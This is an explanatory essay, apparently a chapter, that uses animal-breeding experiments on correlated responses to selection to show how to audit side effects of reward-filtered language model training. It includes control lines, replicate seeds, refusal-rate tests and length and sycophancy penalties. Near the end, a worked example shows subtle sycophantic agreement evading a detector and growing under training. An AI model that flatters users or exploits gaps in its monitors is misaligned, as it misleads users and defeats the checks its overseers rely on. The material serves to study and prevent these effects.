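A model's limited number of weights might also force trade-offs between traits, though it is unclear how often this happens. When Meta's third version of its Llama 2 chat model became worse at rhyming, the cause could have been limited capacity or a shortage of good rhymes in the training set. If it was capacity, a larger model trained the same way should lose less. In OpenAI's experiments on overoptimisation, a larger language model did no better, which suggests that capacity was not the main cause there.

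### The same gain by different routes

Two lines can improve equally in the selected trait and still differ in their side effects. An experiment on the tobacco hornworm, a large caterpillar, shows why. Douhard and colleagues describe two equations for its growth:

pupal weight = critical weight + (remaining growth period × growth rate)

development time = remaining growth period + (critical weight / growth rate)

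The caterpillar begins its transition to adulthood when it reaches the critical weight. It keeps growing for a while afterwards, during the remaining growth period.

Suppose the critical weight is 6 g, the remaining period is 3 days and the caterpillar grows by 2 g a day, so it reaches 12 g in 6 days. Selection for heavier pupae could increase their weight to 13.2 g in two ways. Raising the growth rate to 2.4 g a day would shorten development to 5.5 days, whereas extending the remaining period to 3.6 days would lengthen it to 6.6 days.

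In the real experiment, researchers selected on weight and development time together in four directions. Changes in the three underlying quantities closely accounted for the results in every direction. This is strong evidence for the equations, but the researchers used changes they had measured in the selected lines, so they did not forecast the results from the starting population.

Variants of the myostatin gene give cattle much heavier muscles but also reduce fertility and make calving more difficult. According to van Marle-Köster and Visser, a different gene, callipyge, gives sheep a similar build without these problems, though the meat is less tender.

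The side effect can also depend on when breeders measure the trait. Mice selected for body weight often become fat later in life. In *Side Effects of Selection in Laboratory Animals*, Roberts suggests that this happens because fast early growth requires a large appetite, which does not shrink enough when lean growth slows. The mice have not yet put on much of this fat when breeders select them.

A higher reward can also have several sources. One model's reward may rise because its answers contain more relevant facts, and another's because its answers contain more flattery. Neither the average reward nor the realised heritability of reward shows which of these happened.

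### Testing the correlated-response formula

The formula for a correlated response does not require the breeder to know the route. Dividing it by *σ*(Y) gives the predicted change in an unselected trait Y, in standard deviations, when breeders select on X:

*CR*/*σ*(Y) = *i* × *h*(X) × *h*(Y) × *r*(G)

Swapping X and Y leaves the right-hand side unchanged, so at equal selection intensity, selecting for growth should change immune function by as many standard deviations as selecting for immune function changes growth.

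The poultry experiments did not show this symmetry. Van der Most and colleagues pooled the results and found that selection for growth reduced immune function by 0.8 standard deviations, but selection for immune function had almost no effect on growth on average. They suggest that growth uses much more energy than immune defence, so a stronger immune system takes little away from growth. The comparison is not a strict test of the formula, because the lines may have differed in selection intensity, number of generations and the part of the immune system that breeders selected.

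The near-zero average also hid differences between lines. Zerjal and colleagues studied chickens that breeders had selected for more than 25 years for a strong antibody response to a Newcastle disease vaccine. After 20 generations, their antibody level was about nine times that of the control line. They also responded better to several other vaccines, but they weighed less, ate less and had fewer white blood cells. A breeder relying on the pooled average would not have expected the lower weight.

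Imprecise estimates of genetic correlations are another problem. Rauw and colleagues cite a warning in a standard genetics textbook that these estimates usually have large sampling errors and can differ between populations. For example, estimates of the correlation between milk yield and the wait from calving to first insemination ranged from 0.01 to 0.48. Suppose the selection intensity is 1.4, heritability is 0.25 for milk yield and 0.04 for the wait, and the wait has a standard deviation of 30 days. At the higher correlation, the wait would grow by 2 days per generation, or 20 days over ten generations. At the lower one, it would grow by less than half a day over all ten.

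### Why predictions get worse over generations

Even a perfect estimate can become outdated, because selection changes how common each gene variant is. Suppose genes A and B each have a variant that adds one unit of growth per copy. A's variant also adds one unit of fertility per copy, while B's removes one. Every animal has two copies of each gene.

If a variant has frequency *p*, its gene contributes 2*p*(1 − *p*) to the genetic variance of each trait. Gene A also adds its contribution to the covariance between growth and fertility, while gene B subtracts its own. At the start, A's growth variant is at 50 per cent and B's is at 20 per cent, so A contributes 0.50 and B contributes 0.32. The covariance is 0.50 − 0.32 = 0.18 and the variance of each trait is 0.50 + 0.32 = 0.82, so the genetic correlation is 0.18/0.82, or 0.22.

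Now suppose selection for faster growth multiplies the odds of each growth variant by four, and selection for slower growth divides them by four:

| | Start | After selection for faster growth | After selection for slower growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frequency of A's growth variant | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Frequency of B's growth variant | 20% | 50% | 6% |
| Genetic correlation | 0.22 | −0.22 | 0.49 |
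| Change in growth | – | +1.20 | −0.88 |
| Change in fertility forecast at the start | – | +0.26 | −0.19 |
| Actual change in fertility | – | 0.00 | −0.32 |

In the fast-growing line, fertility rises slightly and then returns to its starting level, after which more selection would lower it. In the slow-growing line, fertility falls more than forecast. Predictions based on the initial correlation between growth and fertility are therefore wrong for both lines, even though the effects of the genes never change.

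Real populations have many more genes, and most of those genes change more slowly than these two. But a similar shift may have occurred in dairy cattle. Rauw and colleagues cite a review that found little or no association between milk yield and poor fertility in data from before 1970, but found unfavourable associations more often after 1975, as yields rose. These associations were between the measured traits, so changes in feeding or management could also explain them.

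A developer can avoid some of this error by recalculating the covariance between reward and each trait from the new model's answers after every round. Breeders of large animals wait years for each generation and often record only a few traits.

### Selecting in one environment for another

Breeders often test animals in conditions that differ from those on the farms where the animals' offspring will live. In *Selection of performance-tested young bulls and indirect responses in commercial beef cattle*, Raidan, Santos and colleagues (2016) compared test results for young Brazilian Nellore bulls with records of related animals in ordinary herds. Breeders had tested 24,910 of the bulls on pasture and 8,103 in feedlots, where cattle are fed in pens.

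Researchers treated daily weight gain in each environment as a separate trait. If the same genes had the same relative effects everywhere, the genetic correlation between environments would be 1. For gain in ordinary pasture herds, the genetic correlation was 0.84 with gain in the pasture tests but only 0.39 with gain in the feedlot tests.

To see how much this matters, they divided the expected response to testing by the expected response to selecting directly in the herd:

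efficiency = *r*(G) × *h*(test) / *h*(herd)

The heritability of daily gain was about 0.26 in both kinds of test and 0.16 in the pasture herds, perhaps because test conditions were more uniform. The efficiency of pasture testing relative to direct selection is therefore 0.84 × √(0.26/0.16), or about 1.07, because the higher heritability more than offsets the imperfect correlation. Feedlot testing has an efficiency of only 0.50, so it produces half the improvement that direct selection would.

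The choice of test also affected an unselected trait. Bulls that gained weight quickly on pasture tended to have female relatives that calved at a younger age, with a genetic correlation of −0.26. For weight gain in feedlots, the correlation was −0.06 and not clearly different from zero. Selecting for weight gain in feedlots would therefore probably miss the reproductive benefit of selecting for it on pasture.

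These responses were calculated, not observed. The final weight of bulls in feedlots predicted weight on pasture well, with a correlation of 0.87, so the problem does not affect every trait. The researchers recommend pasture tests for both kinds of herd, but by their own averages, feedlot tests were more efficient for daily gain in feedlot herds (0.70 compared with 0.47), though the uncertainty ranges overlap. The researchers also counted any herd that received extra energy or protein as a feedlot herd, which may have made the comparison less clear.

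Evidence from offspring supports the same conclusion for pasture. In a study of Canchim cattle that Raidan and colleagues cite, bulls that ranked highest in a pasture test had heavier calves at birth, weaning and 12 months. A bull's rank in a feedlot test made no difference to its calves' weight at weaning or their growth afterwards.

Experiments on mice suggest that selecting in the harsher environment sometimes works better. The geneticist Douglas Falconer and a colleague selected mice for growth on either a rich or a poor diet. Only the gains made on the poor diet lasted when the mice switched diets. In another experiment, Falconer raised mice from both kinds of line on the rich diet. Those from the line selected on the poor diet were heavier and leaner, and the females were better mothers.

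A training loop has the same problem if the developer filters answers to short, clear questions but users ask long, confused ones. The mouse results suggest filtering answers to the harder questions instead, but a reward model may score those answers less accurately. A small trial could compare the two approaches by training one copy of the model on each kind of question and testing both copies on both kinds.

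## Auditing a filtered model against an untrained control

If the two copies in such a trial behave differently, the cause may be a change in test conditions or chance rather than the choice of questions. Breeders have the same problem, so they keep some animals unselected and run the same selection programme several times.

### Control lines

In *The importance of genotype by environment interaction with reference to control populations*, Bray, Bell and King (1962) compared several kinds of control. They bred flour beetles for heavier or lighter pupae over eight generations and deliberately varied the humidity. Their main control was the original stock, which they stored as samples at about 18°C, where the beetles were barely active. In each generation, they bred from one sample and averaged the results with those for new offspring of the original breeding pairs. Other control lines had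 randomly chosen parents in every generation.

In a training loop, a frozen copy of the model corresponds to the stored beetles, and a copy trained on randomly chosen answers corresponds to the lines with random parents.

In one of the experiment's two replicates, pupae in the heavy line gained 0.195 mg in the first generation. The original stock gained 0.153 mg at the same time without selection, because the air had become damper. Without a control, the breeders would have overestimated the response to selection more than fourfold.

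Lines with random parents can drift. In the other replicate, two such lines started at about 2.24 mg, and eight generations later one averaged 2.34 mg and the other 2.12 mg.

Even a stable control can mislead if selection changes how the animals respond to their surroundings. Between generations 6 and 7 of the first replicate, the air became dry again. The heavy line gained 0.33 mg while the original stock lost 0.07 mg, an apparent response to selection of 0.40 mg. But Bray and colleagues had also raised a second batch of offspring from generation 6's parents in dry air. Generation 7 was less than 0.08 mg heavier than that batch, so most of the heavy line's gain came from the change in humidity. A developer can make the same check by rerunning the previous round's model whenever the test settings change, instead of relying on its old scores.

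### Replicate lines

A control does not remove the effects of chance on the selected line. In *Replicated selection for body weight in mice*, researchers divided one strain into six groups, each with a line selected for high weight, a line selected for low weight and an unselected control, with eight breeding pairs per line. Selection was identical in all six groups, but the realised heritability of high weight ranged from 25 to 46 per cent, so a breeder with only one line could have found either figure.

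Chance can also affect the plateau. Careau et al. (2013), in *Quantitative genetics of a selection limit to behavioral evolution*, analysed 31 generations of mice from four lines bred for running on a wheel. The lines differed in how fast they first responded to selection, when they stopped responding and how much the mice ran by then.

The risk of a false conclusion is greater for unselected traits, because researchers can test so many of them. Crabbe, Phillips and colleagues (1990), in *Estimation of Genetic Correlation*, describe how drug researchers commonly breed one pair of lines, one sensitive to a drug and one resistant to it, find that the lines also differ in some other trait, and conclude that the two traits share genes. But random drift affects many genes at once, and Henderson (1997), in *Spurious associations in unreplicated selected lines*, warns that it will often produce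 significant differences in unrelated traits. Measuring more animals doesn't help, because all the animals in a line share the effects of the same drift.

For a language model, a replicate is a whole training run with a new random seed, including new sampling and filtering. Collecting 100,000 answers from one trained model describes that model precisely, but gives little evidence of how another run of the same procedure would turn out.

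If average answer length varies between runs with a standard deviation of 6 words, the average for three filtered copies must differ from the average for three controls by about 14 words to be significant at the 5 per cent level. With five of each, about 9 words is enough.

### Early reports of lost abilities

Meta's developers discovered the decline in Llama 2's rhyming by reading the third version's output, while the model was still improving overall. They had trained that version only on samples from the second. For later versions, they added the best samples from all earlier versions. They reported that this considerably improved performance and dealt with the problem, but gave no figures.

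The fix suggests that the earlier samples contained something the newer ones lacked. But the developers ran no replicates and trained no copy on random samples, so the decline could have come from chance or from fine-tuning in general. As a useful safeguard, they did use both the new and the previous model to write answers for the next batch of human comparisons, which let them compare the two on new prompts at no extra cost.

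Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, measured forgetting more systematically. They taught OpenLLaMA-3B to follow instructions, then ran ten rounds of filtering, keeping the best of 32 answers to each of 2,048 prompts. The reward model scored helpfulness and harmlessness.

Lin and colleagues compared each trained model with the model before filtering. As the reward rose, the model got steadily worse at translating French into English and at reading comprehension. Its score on common-sense questions rose at first and then fell, so a developer who tested only the early rounds would have seen that score improve. The comparison shows a loss of ability, but it doesn't separate the effect of choosing high-scoring answers from the effect of fine-tuning on a narrow set of prompts.

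### Three rounds compared with a measured floor

Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Gains*, measured how much a model appears to change without training, which they call the floor. They ran three rounds of self-training on Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, using 256 mathematics problems per round. One filter, STaR, kept answers that matched the known solution. The other generated eight answers to each problem and kept one that agreed with the majority. They ran the same tests on the trained models and a frozen copy of Qwen3-8B.

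Many evaluations use one answer per problem at a temperature of zero, which is supposed to produce the same answer every time. When Xu and colleagues tested the frozen copy twice this way on 200 problems, it appeared to lose 9 problems and gain 6. Servers process requests in batches, which can change a model's output. In a separate test with 64 requests at a time, 16 of the 200 verdicts changed between runs. With one request at a time, 4 still changed. The model solved one of the problems "lost" in the original test in 90 per cent of 128 samples both times.

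To reduce this noise, they drew 128 samples per problem. At a success rate of 50 per cent, the standard error is √(0.25/128), or 4.4 percentage points. They counted a problem as solved if its success rate was at least two standard errors above 50 per cent, or about 59 per cent, and as unsolved if it was below about 41 per cent. Between those limits, a problem kept its previous status. On the same 200 problems, the frozen copy now appeared to lose one problem and gain none.

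The main test used 1,163 problems that the untrained model solved about half the time:

| Model | Accuracy before and after | Problems gained | Problems lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy (typical result) | Not trained | 10 | 8 |
| Filtered by correct answer (STaR) | 55.0% and 60.6% | 149 | 106 |
| Filtered by majority vote | 55.0% and 59.0% | 145 | 88 |

STaR therefore raised average accuracy by 5.6 points while damaging 106 problems, 13 times the floor. The floor depends on the number of tests. The researchers tested each trained model four times, and four tests of the frozen copy typically gave a floor of 8 lost problems. Comparing only two tests of the frozen copy gave a floor of 5.

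Most of the losses were also large. In 20 comparisons of the frozen copy with itself, no problem's success rate changed by more than 23.4 points. Under each filter, the success rate fell by more than that on over half of the lost problems.

These counts do not show how often filtering damages a model's abilities in general, because Xu and colleagues chose problems on which a change would be easy to see. On the more ordinary set of 200 problems, STaR lost one problem, the same as the floor. The 106 losses are strong evidence that training changed the model, but they do not show that the filter was responsible, because the experiment had no copy trained on randomly chosen answers.

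The results varied between seeds. On a subset of 175 problems, STaR lost 0.70, 0.74 and 0.45 problems for every problem it gained. The figures for the majority-vote filter were 0.55, 1.53 and 1.33, so it lost more problems than it gained with two of the three seeds. A confidence interval based only on the first majority-vote run, on the full set of problems, ran from 0.46 to 0.79 and would not have shown that other seeds could produce a net loss.

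The floor also needs more than one measurement. Xu and colleagues also counted problems that a model failed in all 128 attempts and later solved at least twice. In one comparison of the frozen copy with itself, there were no such problems among 25, which would make any case in a trained model look like a new ability. But across 110 comparisons among 11 tests of the frozen copy, the rate was 5.8 per cent. With only four tests, the estimate could have been anywhere from 2.2 to 9.8 per cent. The extra tests required no additional work, because every training run began with a test of the untrained model.

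Comparing a trained model with a frozen copy does not correct for test conditions that affect the two differently, such as a limit on answer length. Xu and colleagues also trained a model on answers from a much larger one, and it picked up the larger model's wordy style. After one round, 65.3 per cent of its answers ran into the length limit, up from 16.5 per cent before training. It appeared to lose the ability to solve 177 problems, more than either filtered model. Among answers that finished within the limit, though, its accuracy rose from 65.6 to 84.5 per cent. Part of that rise could be because easier problems need shorter answers, but the apparent losses are not reliable evidence of lost ability.

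Training statistics cannot replace a separate test. In one reinforcement-learning run with a majority-vote reward, the vote's accuracy rose from 77.9 to 85.1 per cent between the first and second rounds. Over the same period, the share of test answers that hit the length limit rose from 47 to 96 per cent, as the model fell into endless repetition.

### A loss of refusals that did not hold up

Xu and colleagues also checked whether self-training made the model less likely to refuse harmful requests. On a test of 10 prompts, the refusal rate fell by 10 percentage points, or one prompt. The drop would have been easy to believe because it matched earlier reports that self-training weakens safety.

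They then wrote 50 prompts, sampled four answers to each, and ran the test three times on the same stored models. Refusals changed by −5.0, −1.0 and −0.5 points for the STaR model, and by −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points for the majority-vote model. The 11.5-point drop was statistically significant, but the models had not changed between runs, so the differences between each model's three results came from sampling alone.

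Four answers to one prompt tend to agree, so the 200 answers here contained only as much information as about 70 to 110 independent ones. The smallest change the test could detect with 80 per cent power was therefore about 11 points. Xu and colleagues say only that any change in refusals after self-training was smaller than about 11 points, not that there was none.

Even that bound is approximate. A test with 80 per cent power misses one in five real changes of that size, and the confidence interval for the significant result ran from −19.6 to −3.4 points. The scoring was also crude, because it counted an answer as a refusal only if a typical refusal phrase appeared in the first 400 characters. It would have missed a shift from open refusals to polite evasion.

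The test has too few prompts, and collecting more answers to the same prompts would not fix that. The smallest change it can detect is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts. To detect a drop of 5 points instead of 11, a developer would need about 50 × (11/5)², or 240 prompts.

### A protocol for filtered models

A developer can combine the breeders' controls with these lessons:

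1. Before training, list the traits to test, the prompts, the number of answers and the smallest change that would matter for each trait.
2. Save a frozen copy of the model and test it about ten times. The largest difference between any two tests is the floor.
3. Train at least three filtered copies with different seeds, repeating the sampling and filtering each time. Train the same number of copies on randomly chosen answers, for as many rounds.
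4. Test all the copies under the same settings, with several samples per prompt where single answers are unreliable. Record how many answers hit the length limit.
5. Apply decision rules fixed in advance, and repeat any surprising result with new prompts and new seeds.

For a yes-or-no trait, detecting a change of *d* with 80 per cent power takes about 16*p*(1 − *p*)/*d*² independent answers from each model, where *p* is the share of answers with the trait. If 30 per cent of answers contain a hedge and a change of 4 points would matter, the test requires 16 × 0.21/0.0016, or 2,100, answers from each model. This sample size accounts only for sampling error, so the developer still needs several seeds.

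The hypothetical audit below uses three rules. A change counts as real if every filtered copy differs from the frozen copy in the same direction and by more than the floor. The filter is the likely cause if the filtered copies are also all above or all below every random-answer copy. The developer acts if the filtered copies' average change from the frozen copy exceeds the limit.

| Trait and test | Floor | Random-answer copies | Filtered copies | Limit | Decision |
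|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words per answer, 2,000 prompts | 4 | +1, +3, +4 | +15, +18, +22 | 10 | Filter lengthens answers: correct the reward |
| Answers with a hedge, 2,000 prompts | 3 points | −6, −5, −7 | −7, −5, −6 | 4 points | Real, but not due to the filter: check the fine-tuning settings |
| Refusals of harmful requests, 250 prompts | 4 points | −1, 0, +1 | −3, +1, −2 | 5 points | No loss found: report the smallest change the test could detect |
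| Problems lost, out of 1,000 | 11 | 30, 34, 41 | 85, 70, 92 | 25 | Filter adds to the damage: read the lost problems |
| A rare word, per 10,000 answers | 10 | +2, −3, +4 | +6, +31, −2 | 20 | Unsettled: train more copies |
| Preference for its verse over the frozen copy's, 200 pairs | 7 points from 50% | −1, +2, −3 | −12, −9, −14 | 10 points | Filter harms verse: add verse to the training set |

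In the row for hedging, a developer who compared the filtered model only with the frozen copy would have blamed the reward model.

Three copies of each kind are enough to screen traits but not to settle doubtful cases. If the filter has no effect, the three filtered copies will all score higher or all score lower than the three random-answer copies one time in ten, because 2 of the 20 ways to split six results into two groups of three separate them completely. About two of 20 unaffected traits would show this separation by chance. With five copies of each kind, the chance for each trait falls to 2 in 252.

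A finding of no change is more convincing if the same test can detect a known change. Xu and colleagues checked this with a model trained on a larger model's answers. On 22 competition problems that the untrained model almost never solved, their test detected improvement on 8 to 11 with this model, depending on the seed, and on at most 2 with any form of self-training. A developer could instead train one copy of the model on answers with a planted trait, such as an extra apology in every twentieth answer, and check that the audit detects it.

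Testing can cost more than training. The whole study cost $3,171, most of it for generating answers. Testing frozen models to measure floors cost $340, and three runs each of the refusal test and a general-knowledge test cost $2 in total. For a larger model, the extra training runs would be the expensive part. A developer who can't afford these replicates could run them on a smaller model, though its side effects may differ.

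### Choosing traits nobody has predicted

Traits that covary with reward in the sampled answers belong on the list, but fine-tuning can also change other traits. Three methods can help find those.

Broad behavioural tests should cover abilities that the filter did not measure. For a model filtered on helpfulness, these might include translation, reading comprehension, verse, refusals and long conversations. The original model needs to score high enough on each test for a decline to show. Xu and colleagues expected the majority-vote filter to do more damage where its votes were less reliable. The vote was wrong about 70 per cent of the time on the competition problems, yet the model's score did not fall, because it had solved only 8 of the 60 problems before filtering. A test that the original model passes very easily may also hide a moderate decline.

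**Word-frequency comparisons** can show which words have spread without the developer having to guess them in advance. A researcher noticed ChatGPT's use of "goblin" by chance, but a script can compare every word. The developer draws 10,000 answers to the same prompts from a filtered copy and a random-answer copy, then counts how many answers contain each word or short phrase. Counting answers instead of total uses keeps one repetitive answer from dominating the result.

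With 20,000 words and the usual 5 per cent threshold, as many as 1,000 unaffected words could appear to have changed. A strict correction for this makes the comparison much less sensitive, so a word found in 10 answers from one model would have to appear in about 45 from the other to count as changed. Using the first sample only to pick the 50 most suspicious words, then testing those on fresh answers, is better because about 32 appearances would be enough. Words that become more common in every filtered copy deserve the most attention.

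**Open reading** can reveal changes in tone or reasoning that word counts miss, and Meta's developers noticed the decline in rhyming this way. A reader studies some labelled pairs of answers to the same prompts, one from a filtered copy and one from a random-answer copy, and writes down any differences. The reader then guesses which answer is which in 100 new pairs, presented in shuffled order. Someone guessing at random would get 59 or more right less than 5 per cent of the time.

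A reader who does better than that has found a real difference between those two copies, but may have described it wrongly. The developer can check the description by turning it into a specific trait, such as "opens by praising the question", and counting how often it appears in fresh answers from all the copies. Rare behaviours take more reading. The reader needs about 300 answers to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one example of a behaviour that occurs in 1 per cent of answers.

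The traits that stand out in a first look are partly those that chance has exaggerated, so they need to be checked on fresh answers. In the first run of the general-knowledge test, the majority-vote model scored 10.6 points higher than the untrained model. In two further runs on the same stored models, its lead was 2.0 and 1.5 points.

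## Limiting side effects

If a developer finds in an audit that filtering makes answers longer, they can correct the reward score for length, because a script can measure it. If they can recognise a trait in the text but not score it reliably, editing the training data may help, as when OpenAI removed creature words from ChatGPT's data. For traits nobody has identified, the only options are general restraints, such as a milder filter, which usually reduce the reward more than targeted fixes do.

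### Adding a trait to the score

Breeders who want several improvements at once rank animals by a selection index, a weighted sum of measured traits. H. Fairfield Smith worked out the best weights for plants in 1936, and Lanoy Hazel did the same for animals in 1943:

*b* = *P*⁻¹*Ga*

Here *a* lists the value of one unit of each trait in the breeding goal. *P* contains the variances and covariances of the measured traits, and *G* contains the genetic covariances between the measured traits and the traits in the goal. The result, *b*, lists the weight for each measurement. The formula is a form of regression, and the weighted sum it gives is the best predictor of the value an animal will pass on.

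A developer has no *G*, but it may be enough to weight each trait by its value times its realised heritability. The formula reduces to this rule if each trait's response equals its own selection differential times its realised heritability.

Suppose a standard deviation of hedging is worth half as much as a standard deviation of reward, both traits have the same realised heritability, and their correlation is −0.2. The index is reward + 0.5 × hedging, with both traits in standard deviations. Under best-of-4, selecting on reward alone raises average reward in the kept answers by 1.03 and lowers average hedging by 0.21. Selecting on the index raises reward by 0.90 and hedging by 0.30.

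It can be hard to say what a hedge is worth. In 1959 Oscar Kempthorne and Arne Nordskog avoided a similar problem with the restricted index, which makes as much progress as possible while keeping the predicted change in a chosen trait at zero. For a single trait *g* with correlation *ρ* to reward *r*, both in standard deviations, the restricted score is *r* − *ρg*:

1. Its covariance with the trait is *ρ* − *ρ* = 0, so the filter no longer favours the trait.
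2. Its variance is 1 − *ρ*², and so is its covariance with the original reward.
3. Selection at intensity *i* therefore raises the original reward by *i*(1 − *ρ*²)/√(1 − *ρ*²), or *i*√(1 − *ρ*²).

The developer keeps 98 per cent of the gain in reward if the trait's correlation with reward, *ρ*, is 0.2, and 80 per cent if it is 0.6. If answer length has a standard deviation of 60 words and a correlation of 0.2 with reward, the penalty is 0.2/60, or about 0.003 points per word. At *n* = 16, this penalty prevents a 21-word increase in the average length of the kept answers and lowers the gain in reward from 1.77 to 1.73.

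Correcting the reward for length may lower the raw reward of the selected outputs without lowering their quality. Suppose the raw reward combines true quality with an irrelevant preference for length, and its correlation with length is 0.6. Filtering on the raw reward then achieves 80 per cent of the possible gain in quality, while filtering on the corrected reward achieves all of it.

Zero covariance between reward and the trait guarantees zero shift only if the two are jointly normal. Otherwise, the highest-scoring answers may still be unusually long. A developer can rank a set of labelled answers under several penalties and choose the one that leaves the kept answers at their ordinary length. The developer needs to recalculate both the covariance and the penalty after each round.

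### The smallest correction for sycophancy

Shapira and colleagues derive a similar correction for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. They consider all the models that agree with a user's mistake no more often than the base model does, and find the one closest in KL divergence to the model that ordinary training would produce. Their sixth theorem shows that training reaches it by subtracting a penalty *λ* from the reward of every agreeing answer:

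*λ* = max{0, (1/*β*) × log(*m*₁/*m*₀)}

Here *β* is the strength of optimisation, *m*₁ is the average of *e*^(*βr*) over agreeing answers, and *m*₀ is the same average over correcting answers. Ordinary training multiplies the odds of agreement by *m*₁/*m*₀, and the penalty multiplies them by *e*^(−*βλ*). The formula sets *λ* so that these two effects cancel, or to zero if training already reduces agreement. A restricted index would instead hold agreement at its old level even when training would otherwise reduce it.

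The right penalty depends on the strength of optimisation. In the earlier invented example, agreeing answers had the higher average reward, but a few excellent corrections scored highest. When *β* is close to zero, the right penalty is 0.75, the gap between the two average rewards. It falls to 0.68 at *β* = 0.1 and 0.11 at *β* = 0.5. At *β* = 1 no penalty is needed, because the few excellent corrections outweigh the agreeing answers.

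In principle, every prompt needs its own penalty. Shapira and colleagues consider that impractical at scale and likely to generalise poorly, so they also derive a single penalty for all prompts in which the user is mistaken. This penalty keeps average agreement across those prompts from rising, though agreement can still rise on some and fall on others. They cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting an agreement signal from the reward reduced sycophancy under best-of-*n*. However, they have not tested whether their minimal correction preserves more of training's benefits than cruder penalties do.

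### Detectors that miss some cases

Both corrections require a way to detect the trait. For sycophancy, Shapira and colleagues suggest a language model used as a judge, a small trained classifier, or a probe of the model's internal activity. They warn that any of these will make errors, partly because an answer can endorse a mistake through selective framing without openly agreeing with it. Training against the detector may then favour the answers it misses.

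Suppose 60 per cent of answers correct the user, 36 per cent agree bluntly and 4 per cent agree subtly. The detector catches all the blunt agreement and none of the subtle kind. Each round of selection would triple the odds of both kinds of agreement relative to correction, but the penalty exactly cancels this increase for blunt agreement.

After three rounds, the subtle answers have grown 27-fold relative to the others and make up 53 per cent of the total. True agreement has risen from 40 to 71 per cent, while the rate measured by the detector has fallen from 36 to 18 per cent. The detector caught 90 per cent of the agreeing answers at the start, so it would have looked reliable in a test on the base model's answers. Testing it again on each round's kept answers, with human labels, would reveal the problem. The audit should also use a different detector from the one in the score.

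### A correlation that survives the correction

A correction can fail even with perfect measurements, because it removes only the observed correlation. Pig breeders had this problem when they tried to improve feed efficiency without slowing growth. Their usual measure, residual feed intake, is the amount a pig eats minus the amount expected from its growth and leanness, so by construction it is uncorrelated with measured growth.

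Shirali, Varley and Jensen (2018), in *Bayesian estimation of direct and correlated responses to selection*, found that this measure still had a genetic correlation of 0.35 with growth in pigs on an Irish farm. Selecting the best 10 per cent of pigs on this measure would lower feed intake by 0.233 kg a day but also lower daily growth by 0.035 kg, about 3 per cent of the average. The adjustment for growth had removed too little because intake and growth had a genetic correlation of 0.82, while their measured values had a correlation of only 0.68.

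When Shirali and colleagues adjusted for the genetic relationship instead, the predicted change in growth was close to zero. The predicted fall in feed intake was smaller, at 0.151 kg, but part of the larger fall would have come from breeding slower-growing pigs. These are estimates of the selected animals' genetic merit, not changes observed in later generations.

The size of the problem varies. Shirali and colleagues cite estimates from other pig populations that range from −0.07 to 0.20. *Genetic parameters for body weight and different definitions of residual feed intake* (Mebratie, Madsen and colleagues, 2019) reports genetic correlations between the usual measure and weight gain in broiler chickens of 0.32 for males and 0.20 for females. In birds tested six days younger, the correlations were 0.11 and 0.12, not clearly different from zero.

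A developer could have the same problem with length. Even if the kept answers are no longer than average after a correction, fine-tuning on their other traits may still lengthen the new model's answers. The simple rule for index weights assumes this does not happen.

A trial round can show whether a penalty on a trait keeps that trait from changing. Suppose the new model's answers grow by 12 words without a penalty and by 3 words with a penalty of 0.0033 points per word. If the effect is linear, a penalty of 0.0044 points per word would keep their length unchanged. Each trial needs several random seeds and test prompts from outside the training set.

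### Traits left out of the goal

An index protects only the traits its designer includes. *Evaluation of selection strategies in dual-purpose and specialized breeding of indigenous chicken* (Miyumo, Wasike and colleagues, 2024) simulated a Kenyan breeding programme with genetic estimates from 3,360 birds. One breeding goal included only production traits (live weight, growth, age at first egg and number of eggs). Under this goal, daily feed intake rose by 6.5 g per generation, and the birds' antibody response to a Newcastle disease vaccine weakened.

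Adding feed intake and antibody response to the goal made both improve instead of worsen. But the gain in live weight fell from 47 to 35 g per generation, and other traits outside the goal declined faster. Egg weight fell by 1.73 g per generation instead of 0.85 g, and fertility by 1.23 percentage points instead of 1.01.

The total economic response also fell, from $49.83 to $40.01. Miyumo and colleagues consider the broader goal unattractive by this measure, though they say the choice should depend on local feed supplies and disease. The comparison favours the narrow goal because that goal's total leaves out the cost of the extra feed and the weaker antibody response.

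Another index held fertility, hatchability, egg weight and two measures of body size constant. When it aimed to improve only production traits, feed intake still rose and antibody response still fell, because the index did not restrict them. The programme would reach its production targets in about 7.5 years. Adding targets for feed use and immunity would extend this to 11.2 years.

Restrictions are especially expensive when the correlation is strong. Nguyen, Martínez-Álvaro and colleagues (2026), in *Optimisation of selection for methane mitigation by integrating production traits*, estimated the effects of breeding beef cattle for lower methane emissions. They measured methane from 287 steers in sealed chambers and used genetic markers to estimate correlations with growth and carcass weight. These are the expected results of selecting the best 10 per cent:

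| Trait | Selecting on methane alone | Selecting on methane adjusted for growth and carcass weight |
|---|---|---|
| Methane | −20.6% | −13.7% |
| Daily growth | −9.7% | No clear change |
| Carcass weight | −4.9% | No clear change |
| Feed intake | −10.7% | −4.8% |

The adjusted measure keeps 66 per cent of the reduction in methane. The restricted-index formula predicts a similar figure of √(1 − 0.41), or 77 per cent, because growth and carcass weight together explain about 41 per cent of the genetic variance in methane, based on the estimated correlations. But these correlations are very uncertain. The one between methane and growth was 0.58, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.04 to 1.00.

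Nguyen and colleagues also tried changing the signal instead of correcting it. They predicted methane from 41 microbial genes in the animals' rumens, chosen because their abundance was associated with both lower methane and faster growth. They estimated that selecting on this signal would cut methane by 14 per cent with no clear effect on growth. The estimate may be optimistic, because they used the same animals to choose the genes and estimate the response. A developer could similarly look for a reward model that ranks quality equally well but gives less extra reward for length, and test it on answers that were not used to choose it.

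### Reversing a decline in dairy fertility

Adding a neglected trait to an index can also reverse damage, as long as variation remains. In 2003 the US Department of Agriculture began evaluating dairy bulls on their daughters' pregnancy rates and added the trait to net merit, its main index for ranking bulls. Holstein fertility, which had declined for decades, then levelled off and began to recover. More farmers were also using hormone treatments to time insemination, so the recovery wasn't due to breeding alone.

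Breeders can compensate for fertility's low heritability by averaging many records. In the earlier example, the wait from calving to first insemination had a heritability of 0.04 and a genetic standard deviation of 6 days. With that heritability, the correlation between a single record and a cow's true genetic merit is 0.2. At a selection intensity of 1.4, cows chosen on one record each would therefore be genetically better than average by only 1.4 × 0.2 × 6, or 1.7 days. If breeders instead judge bulls on 100 daughters each, the correlation rises to 0.71, and the selected bulls are better than average by about 6 days.

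When a developer's labels for a trait are noisy, averaging several independent judgements of each answer can likewise make it easier to select on the trait, but it does not remove errors that all the judges share.

### Filtering less

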